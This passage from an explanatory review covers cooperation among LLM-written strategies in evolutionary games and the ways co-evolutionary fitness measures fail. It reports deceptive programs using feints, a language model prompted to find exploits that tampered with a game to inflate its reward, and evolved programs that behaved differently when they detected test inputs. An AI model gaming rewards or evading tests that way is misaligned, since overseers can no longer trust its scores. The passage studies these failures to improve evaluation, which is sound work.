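If payoffs were equal, a type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so that share is the baseline for judging any result. Luck matters a lot in populations this small. When TFT and ALLD start in equal numbers, TFT earns 26 per cent more than ALLD but still loses in 42 per cent of cases.

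### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral instructions

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the 2025 design to four newer models from three companies. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. The first described the game plainly, the second disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and revise its answer to the plain prompt. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

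The Moran process then ran in populations of 12. For each match, an agent drew a strategy at random from the 25 for its attitude. Populations began with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. In the noisy versions, every move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which aggressive agents took over, for the plain, disguised and revised prompts, in that order.

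| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |
| Baseline | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

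Without noise, aggressive agents took over less often than the baseline in every case. From the balanced start, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. The difference between these two attitudes matters little, because neutral strategies from the plain prompt cooperated with one another in 88 to 100 per cent of rounds.

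Noise helped aggressive agents in every balanced population and raised their success above the baseline in three. In noisy populations with an aggressive majority, their success exceeded the baseline in three of 12 cases. Zúñiga Bolívar counts only two, but the 70 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also above the 67 per cent baseline.

The attitude labels limit what we can learn about cooperation from these percentages. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies from the plain prompt earned 1.02 points per round against one another, close to the payoff for mutual defection. Claude's revised aggressive strategies earned 2.43, so a takeover by them would keep most of the benefits of cooperation. The instructions also fixed the starting mix, since eight of the 12 agents in a balanced population had cooperative or neutral instructions.

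Population size affects the results too. With GPT-5.4 Mini's plain strategies and eight aggressive agents, a cooperative agent initially averaged 1.58 points per round and an aggressive one 1.04, but aggressive agents still took over in 22 per cent of runs. This would happen less often in a larger population with the same proportions. Each run also ended once only one attitude remained, so the runs couldn't show whether defectors would later return, as they do after ALLC has spread by drift.

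Each model wrote only one set of strategies per prompt, so the 500 runs repeat only the selection process, not the writing of the strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between companies, but each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, and the two Google models differed substantially from each other. The company is therefore a useful predictor in these data, but it has not been shown to cause the differences.

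### Programs that can read one another's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing its moves. This makes cooperation possible even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3. A player who switches to a different program earns at most 1, because the other program then defects. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

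Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand such code. They showed the models 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and asked whether each would cooperate with ALLC for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no informative class names, and 84 per cent when all names were scrambled.

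Kimi K2, a model with openly available weights, then wrote programs for two games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins in two colours, and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Over ten stages, each player revised its program after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. Every player's objective was to maximise payoff, but some had instructions to avoid deception and exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

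Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o to classify the programs. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied its logic. Deceptive players attempted exploitation most often, and were the only ones to use feints (code designed to mislead) with any frequency. Players that simply maximised payoff combined defence and exploitation. One deceptive program for the Coin Game listed its possible moves, predicted a greedy reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

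The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated dilemma they also became simpler and moved towards variants of TFT. The later results therefore depend more on ordinary reciprocity and revision between stages than on programs reading each other's code during a game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner estimated evolutionary success by putting the average payoffs from all pairings into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, players that simply maximised payoff took over from every starting mix. In the repeated dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting shares determined which type prevailed. The analysis covered three fixed types, with payoffs based on ten runs per pairing. Players did not write new programs as the shares changed, although a deceptive player might well write a different program among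 deceivers than among cooperators.

### New strategies in the donor game

An earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), included such rewriting. In its donor game, 12 agents started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give away any amount, and their recipients received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so agents could not reward or punish a partner directly. They could use reputation, because each donor saw what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

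In each generation, Vallinder and Hughes kept the six richest agents and gave those agents' strategies and scores to a language model, which wrote six new strategies. They ran this process for ten generations, five times for each of three models, with all agents in a run using the same model.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became more cooperative on average, and they did so in just three of five runs. Average donations in the first generation were 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspected that cooperation grows only if initial donations exceed a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one. Such a threshold would resemble the minimum share that TFT needs to spread among defectors. Gemini 1.5 Flash's populations made little lasting progress, and GPT-4o's declined in all five runs. Companies have since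 replaced these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In its best run, the survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude strategies were often more generous than the surviving strategies they were based on, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design could not rule out a bias in how the models rewrote strategies.

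### Groups of four and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups instead of pairs. For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies under collective instructions and 512 under selfish ones. Then 512 simulated users each chose a model and a type of instruction, and received a random strategy from the matching set. Users tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more, and occasional mutations changed a user's model or instruction. No model wrote new strategies during the run.

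The users' strategies played for 20 rounds in groups of four or 64 and received only the number of members who had cooperated in the previous round. The games were a public-goods game, a collective-risk game in which half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a shared-resource game in which overuse could destroy the resource. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent, the lowest possible group total, to 100 per cent, the highest.

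| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The public-goods game shows why larger groups do worse. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally, so in a group of four a contributor gets back half a unit for each unit given, but in a group of 64 only 1/32 of a unit. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, who earn a lot and attract imitators. This almost never happens in groups of 64. A member of a large group also cannot withhold cooperation from one defector without harming everyone else.

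### Selection in the collective-risk game

Population size can matter even when group size stays the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) studied another collective-risk game, in which language models chose their contributions directly, round by round. Six players had 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target was 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the total fell short, everyone lost all remaining savings with probability *p*.

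Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in groups of one or two models, then calculated which of five models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, where everyone played in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute least. At *p* = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games under selection, compared with 76 per cent when every model was equally likely.

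This happens because whoever contributes less always earns more than the others in the same group, even when the group fails. Suppose five players contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18. The total is 118, so at *p* = 0.9 the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. The sixth player has reduced its payoff from 20 to 2.2 but still earns more than everyone it is compared with. In a larger population, imitators can also compare it with members of successful groups, who keep 20.

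In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed an equal share, at *p* = 0.5 and 0.9. The change already occurred with seven or eight agents. At *p* = 0.1, selection still favoured Qwen3-235B in both populations. The results held when Huynh and colleagues strengthened selection, but not when they made it weak or removed one of the leading models.

### Different games behind the different results

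The studies differ in ways that could explain much of their apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | Players per game | Population | Can players target a defector? | New strategies under selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attitudes | 2 | 12 | yes | no |
| Open-source games | 2 | treated as infinite | yes | no |
| Donor game | 2 | 12 | through reputation | yes |
| Groups of simulated users | 4 or 64 | 512 | no | no |
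| Collective risk, five models | 6 | 6 or 30 | no | no |

In pairs that met for 1,000 rounds without noise, the aggressive strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini produced from the plain prompt took over in only 2 per cent of balanced runs. But in groups of 64, users of its selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population in the public-goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. Reciprocators can refuse to cooperate with an aggressive partner in a pair, but a selfish member of a large group still shares in what others contribute.

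Willis and colleagues reported in the first version of their abstract, in February 2026, that more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The revised abstract and conclusions no longer include this comparison. The February claim can be true even if the cooperative bias persists, although Zúñiga Bolívar saw a tension between them. GPT-5.4 Mini's plain aggressive strategies averaged 1.05 points per round, compared with 1.81 for those of the older ChatGPT-4o. A population of these newer defectors would be worse off, but their low payoffs make it easier for cooperators to displace them in repeated two-player games.

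Allowing new strategies does not by itself protect cooperation. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but remained prosocial when it acted on groups. The level of selection similarly affected helping among robots with different genomes.

### What selection added

The next table compares the level of cooperation before and after selection in Zúñiga Bolívar's balanced populations without noise, using the plain prompt. The comparison is direct because the set of strategies is fixed. The table's figures combine the reported cooperation rates between attitudes with the reported chances of takeover.

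| Model | Cooperative moves at the start | Cooperative moves after takeover, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 41% | 93% |

Selection raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose aggressive strategies already cooperated fairly often. In every case, the increase depended on strategies that cooperated with one another. For three of the models, these strategies also mostly refused to cooperate with aggressive partners, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with them in 63 per cent of rounds. The models supplied all these strategies at the start, even when given neutral instructions. Their training data probably contributed, since TFT and similar strategies are widely known.

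Another way to detect behaviour that models had before selection is to remove any reason to cooperate. In the collective-risk game with *p* = 0, savings are safe whatever the group does, so a contribution only wastes the player's units. Four of Huynh and colleagues' five models still contributed between 18 and 37 units each. Removing words such as "must" and "disaster" from the prompt made little difference. When the prompt also stated that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution fell to 0.3 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's to 1.4, but Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7. Much of this apparent cooperation was therefore a default response when the prompt left the goal unstated, and selection played no part in it.

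If a model rewrites strategies during the run, the starting level is not an adequate baseline. The experiment needs a neutral control, in which the experimenter removes and copies agents at random but keeps the same rewriting procedure. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used this control in an October 2026 experiment on arithmetic. Each population had 20 agents that differed only in their prompts, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote when it replaced an agent.

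In a market that penalised wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. It also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 per cent, so a before-and-after comparison of the market alone could have overstated selection's effect about twofold. However, the neutral rise was not statistically significant in ten runs, and the neutral condition replaced about two agents per round compared with 0.74 in the market, which gave any bias in rewriting more opportunity to affect accuracy. When the market instead charged for the length of answers, accuracy fell to 10 per cent. Selection must have caused this fall, because rewriting tended to raise accuracy.

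For the donor game, the equivalent control would keep six randomly chosen agents each generation and have the model write six new strategies based on theirs. The prompt would still have to present the chosen agents' strategies as advice from the best performers, because that description may affect what the model writes. If donations rose as much as they did when the best performers were kept, the rewriting alone would be enough to explain Claude's increasing generosity.

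## Failures of the fitness measure

A neutral control can show whether selection caused a score to rise, but this is useful only while the score measures what the experimenter wants. In co-evolution, the score often stops measuring this. Because opponents also change, the score may not reveal a decline in ability, a problem known as the Red Queen effect. Two populations can also give each other the maximum score without either improving at the task.

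### Different failures with similar scores

When two populations play each other, their score curves can be flat whether both are steadily improving, cycling through the same strategies, or losing abilities that current opponents don't test. An experimenter needs other observations to tell these cases apart.

| What is happening | Scores | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| both sides improve | near 50% for each | current players beat those of every earlier generation |
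| cycling | near 50%, or swinging around it | current players beat the last generation but lose to a much earlier one |
| forgetting | near 50% | current players lose to a kind of opponent that their ancestors could beat |
| lost challenge | 0% for one side, 100% for the other | all members of a population have the same score |
| collusion | high and steady for both, if the game allows it | both sides do badly with unfamiliar partners |

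### Cycling and forgetting in number games

In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack reduced co-evolution to games between numbers. An observer can see each player's true quality, but the algorithm receives only the results of the games. In the simplest game, the higher number wins. In two others, each player has a pair of numbers, and the rules determine which of them counts.

Under one rule, two players compare only the number on which they are closer, and the player with the higher value wins. A population can get worse under this rule even though each new player beats the previous one. For example, (2, 9) beats (6, 8) because they are closer on the second number, and 9 is higher than 8. Then (3, 6) beats (2, 9) because they are closer on the first number, and 3 is higher than 2. A population that adopts each winner has moved from (6, 8) to (3, 6), which is lower on both numbers. Since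 (6, 8) beats (3, 6), the population can return to its starting point and repeat the cycle. Every step in this cycle is a clear win, whereas one step in the cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC usually depends on neutral drift.

Under the other rule, only the number on which the players differ most counts. Suppose most opponents are near (3, 4). Players with (8, 6) and (8, 2) both beat them on the first number, so mutation can reduce the second from 6 to 2 without lowering fitness. If opponents with (8, 5) then appear, the player with (8, 6) beats them and the one with (8, 2) loses. The population has lost a skill because its opponents stopped testing it, much as cooperators that meet only cooperators can lose the ability to retaliate.

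An algorithm can also forget the solution itself. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) cites a simple local search method that does this when searching for a Nash equilibrium.

### Opponents that are too strong

In the simplest number game, suppose one population has numbers from 40 to 45 and the other from 60 to 65. Every member of the first population loses every match against the second, so selection can't favor 45 over 40 or 65 over 60. Researchers call this disengagement or loss of gradient.

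Watson and Pollack encoded a number as the count of ones in a string of bits, which makes high numbers hard to keep. In a string of 100 bits with 65 ones, a random flip turns a one into a zero 65 per cent of the time. Without selection, both populations drift towards 50 until they overlap and their matches become informative again, by which time all the progress above 50 may be lost.

John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed a way to prevent disengagement in 2004. They compared overly strong tests to parasites that kill their hosts, and reduced the reward for beating everyone. If *x* is a test's number of victories divided by that of the most successful test, its score is

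2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²,

where *v*, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. The score is highest when *x* equals *v*.

| Victories relative to the strongest test | Score, *v* = 1 | Score, *v* = 0.75 | Score, *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With *v* = 0.75, selection favours tests that some candidates can pass, so the candidates' scores continue to differ. But the rule can't restore the contest once every test beats every candidate, because *x* is then 1 for every test and all tests score the same. The designer also has to choose *v* without knowing how uneven the contest will become.

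Lehre and Lin proved how useful a well-matched opponent can be. In their problem, a design passes a test if its bit string contains at least as many ones as the test's. The goal is to find a design and a test that both consist almost entirely of ones. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time if it treats each pair of design and test as one candidate and scores the pair by whether the design passes. Most candidates have the same score, so the algorithm moves among them without direction.

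The co-evolutionary version alternates between improving the design and improving the test. If the design has 60 ones and the test has 61, the algorithm searches for a design with at least 61 ones. After finding it, the algorithm searches for a test with at least 62. Starting from strings of zeros, it comes close to the goal in polynomial expected time if the mutation rate is low and each parent has enough offspring. The proof depends on the two counts staying close together. If the test has far more ones than the design, every new design fails, so the algorithm is again choosing at random.

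### Opponents that are too easy

Two populations can also stop challenging each other because both benefit from easy tests. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack studied this in 1998 with a prediction game. One population generates strings of ones and zeros, and a second, "friendly" population tries to predict them. The generators gain when the friendly predictors succeed.

If those were the only two populations, a generator that always produced 1 and a predictor that always guessed 1 would both get the maximum score. Neither could gain by changing, since a more complicated string would only cause mistakes. Ficici and Pollack call this a mediocre stable state, and other researchers often call it collusion. Such perfect accommodation would be a success for the robots that push a crate together, but it is a failure in this game because the experimenter wanted increasingly complex strings and better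 predictors.

Ficici and Pollack therefore added a third population of "hostile" predictors, and rewarded generators for being predictable to the friendly ones and unpredictable to the hostile ones. An endless string of ones is a poor strategy in this setup, because a hostile predictor can learn it as easily as a friendly one. They also used information theory to measure the agents' complexity independently of their scores. High scores alone could mean either that both populations are very skilled or that they have settled on something trivial.

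### Too much mutation

Progress can also stop when the opponents are suitable but mutation destroys good candidates too quickly. Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, proved this for an algorithm with two competing populations of bit strings. If *x* and *y* are the numbers of ones in a string from each population, and *n* is the length of the strings, the payoff is

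(*x* − *βn*)(*y* − *αn*),

apart from a constant. This is called a bilinear problem, because the payoff is linear in *x* when *y* is fixed and linear in *y* when *x* is fixed. The first population tries to raise the payoff and the second tries to lower it.

With *n* = 100 and *α* = *β* = 0.5, the payoff is (*x* − 50)(*y* − 50). When *y* is above 50, the first population gains by increasing *x*. Once *x* is also above 50, the second gains by reducing *y*. When *y* falls below 50, the first gains by reducing *x*, and once *x* is below 50, the second gains by increasing *y*. The populations can therefore cycle around the Nash equilibrium at (50, 50).

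To choose parents, the algorithm draws two pairs, each with one string from each population. It keeps the first pair if neither member would do better by switching to its counterpart in the other pair, and otherwise keeps the second. This comparison can be circular too. It ranks (30, 40) above (60, 30), (40, 70) above (30, 40), (70, 60) above (40, 70), and (60, 30) above (70, 60).

The algorithm then flips each bit with probability *χ*/*n*, so *χ* is the average number of flips per string. Lehre proved that, on some problems of this type, the algorithm comes close to the equilibrium in polynomial time with high probability. His theorem requires *α* above 0.8, populations of at least 2,000 ln *n* (about 9,200 for strings of 100 bits) and *χ* below about 0.012, or roughly one flip in 80 strings. In his experiments, the algorithm found the exact equilibrium for any *α* and *β* with suitable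 settings, so these conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

If *χ* is above ln 2, or about 0.69, the same algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time. This holds for every problem that doesn't have too many solutions, so the bilinear payoff is not the cause. The selection step copies any given string less than twice per generation on average, and a long string escapes mutation with probability about e^(−*χ*). The expected number of exact copies is therefore below 2e^(−*χ*), which is less than 1 when *χ* exceeds ln 2. Mutation then destroys even the best string faster than selection can copy it. Lehre calls this critical rate an error threshold and believes his proof is the first for co-evolution.

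A common default, an average of one flip per string, is above this threshold of 0.69. An algorithm with stronger selection can tolerate more mutation, so the threshold applies only to this selection rule. On a plot of scores, a run above the threshold may look like cycling, but better opponents would not help it. The experimenter has to reduce mutation or strengthen selection.

### Keeping past opponents

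The usual remedy for cycling and forgetting is an archive of past opponents, such as Rosin and Belew's hall of fame. Take the number game in which two players are compared only on the number where they are closer, and the higher value wins. Suppose the current opponent is (2, 9) and the archive contains (6, 8). A newcomer with (3, 6) beats the current opponent but loses to the archived one, while a newcomer with (7, 10) beats both. Without the archive, both newcomers would get the same perfect score.

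*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share one computer memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. In every round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) wrote and modified programs to find a new champion that could beat earlier ones. The researchers varied how many earlier champions each new champion had to face, and ran the process from 96 different starting programs.

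Cycling was measured by counting groups of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. There were 77 per cent fewer such groups when new programs faced up to ten earlier champions than when they faced only the latest. Playing against past opponents had also reduced cycling in earlier self-play systems.

The researchers also tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that the champions had not faced during evolution. The share that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds with every archive size, even when the only opponent was the latest champion. The archive therefore explains the reduction in cycling better than it explains the improvement against unfamiliar programs. That improvement may come from facing a series of different opponents.

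A comparison with fixed opponents supports this explanation. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie 96.3 per cent of the human-written programs, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 per cent. A program's high success rate against its training opponent was a poor guide to its performance against others.

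Besides the archive, these experiments used another safeguard, which preserved variety within each round by keeping the best program for each combination of two behaviours, the number of parallel processes the program started and the amount of memory it used. When the researchers removed this safeguard, performance fell, especially in later rounds. The archive also changes more slowly as it grows, because each new champion is a smaller part of it, and by the tenth round the latest champion is one opponent in ten.

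Beating all past champions is a reasonable goal in Core War, which is purely adversarial, but in a social dilemma it can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an archive from a cooperative period contains equal numbers of ALLC and TFT players. Over ten rounds, ALLD averages 32 points against them and TFT averages 30, so selection against the archive favours defection. In an evolving population, the spread of ALLD would make ALLC rare and remove this advantage, but archived ALLC players never disappear.

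An experimenter could put more retaliators and defectors into the archive, but that choice would determine how well cooperators score. The Core War results therefore don't show that archives would stop the cycle of reciprocity and defection. To test this, researchers would have to run a social dilemma with and without an archive, and record both how often players cooperate with current partners and how they score against past ones.

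### Case reports of exploited scores

In all these failures, the matches follow the rules the designer intended, but evolution can also find flaws in the rules or in the program that computes the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results, many of them about such flaws.

In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program, an evolved neural network that could output very large coordinates, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited. The score counted these wins correctly, but they didn't indicate skill at the game.

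Larry Yaeger described a different kind of flaw in his 1994 account of Polyworld, a simulated world of evolving creatures. In an early version, parents lost no energy when they gave birth, although their offspring contained energy that others could eat. A sedentary population evolved that lived largely by mating and eating its young. If a newborn contains 10 units of energy and its parents lose none, every birth adds 10 units of food to the world. Checking that total energy stays constant, apart from known gains and losses, would reveal this error even if nobody had predicted the behaviour.

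Tampering by one candidate can affect the scores of all the others. In an experiment on automatic program repair, candidates scored well if their output matched the contents of certain target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. Selection could no longer favour any candidate, including the one that had deleted the files. The experimenters noticed because many perfect solutions appeared suddenly, and when they read the programs, they found that they were broken.

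Other cases in the collection look like cheating but involve no faulty measure. Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s, has no fitness score that a designer chose. Parasites evolved there that used their neighbours' copying instructions, so they could be shorter and quicker to copy. Some programs also ran the code of identical neighbours to their mutual benefit, and cheats then evolved that took processing time from them. In the experiments with robots that could signal near food, some switched on their lights but drove behind the food, where others couldn't see them. These robots still found food, as the score required, and only their way of concealing it was surprising.

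Cooperation can also persist for reasons unrelated to its benefits. In the Aevol simulation, organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. Researchers first let secretion evolve when this reduction was small, then made it larger. Most populations soon stopped secreting, but some continued even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes essential for survival, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to be harmful. Someone who looked only at the level of cooperation could have concluded that cooperating was still beneficial overall.

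Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes can show that a failure is possible. It also gives good evidence of how a failure worked where the researchers found the cause, corrected it and saw the behaviour disappear. It can't show how common such failures are, because Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions, without counting the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The accounts also depend on researchers' own reports of what surprised them, and some details come only from personal communication.

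Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common. That is plausible, but collecting surprising stories on request can't show how common they are. Published papers have the opposite bias because they usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the versions that researchers had to correct. A survey of all experiments, including the uneventful ones, would give a better estimate. Lehman and colleagues suggest asking researchers how often their results surprise them.

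### Checking what has evolved

The most direct check on co-evolved agents is to test them with partners that were not used in training. This can expose forgetting, collusion and strategies that work only against the training opponents. The new partners have to be varied enough, because agents that have learned only to cooperate will also do well with unfamiliar cooperators. An experimenter who uses these partners to choose the best candidate needs another set to measure its performance. Kumar and colleagues describe a program that beat 80 per cent of the human-written programs, but they picked it to illustrate strong performance, so a program chosen without looking at those results would probably do less well.

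A second measure that plays no part in selection can show whether a rising fitness score reflects the intended change. In a repeated dilemma, this could be the share of cooperative moves with unfamiliar partners. In a team task, it could be each member's contribution, which would reveal idle teammates. Equality alone would be a poor measure in a shared-resource game, because a group in which everyone maintains the resource and nobody consumes it is perfectly equal.

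Experimenters should also take such measurements under the conditions that matter. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. Copying speeds still began to rise, because programs evolved that stopped copying when they received the test inputs.

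Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally stopped the increase by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

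Extra measures don't help if candidates can alter the data behind them. Gallego prompted a language model to find exploits, and it raised both the reward and the measured social welfare by tampering with the game. The scoring program should therefore run separately, with its own record of events that candidates can read but not change.

Finally, someone has to look at what the agents do. Lehman and colleagues recommend watching simulated solutions regularly and searching for ways an agent could exploit the set-up. In one of their cases, Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and scored them by how high they raised the body part that had started closest to the ground. Some scores were nearly ten times higher than before. He watched those creatures and saw tall poles with heavy heads that fell over and swung their feet into the air. In the five-in-a-row tournament, the record of moves would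 have been enough to reveal the problem, since a player can't place five stones in a row with a single move.
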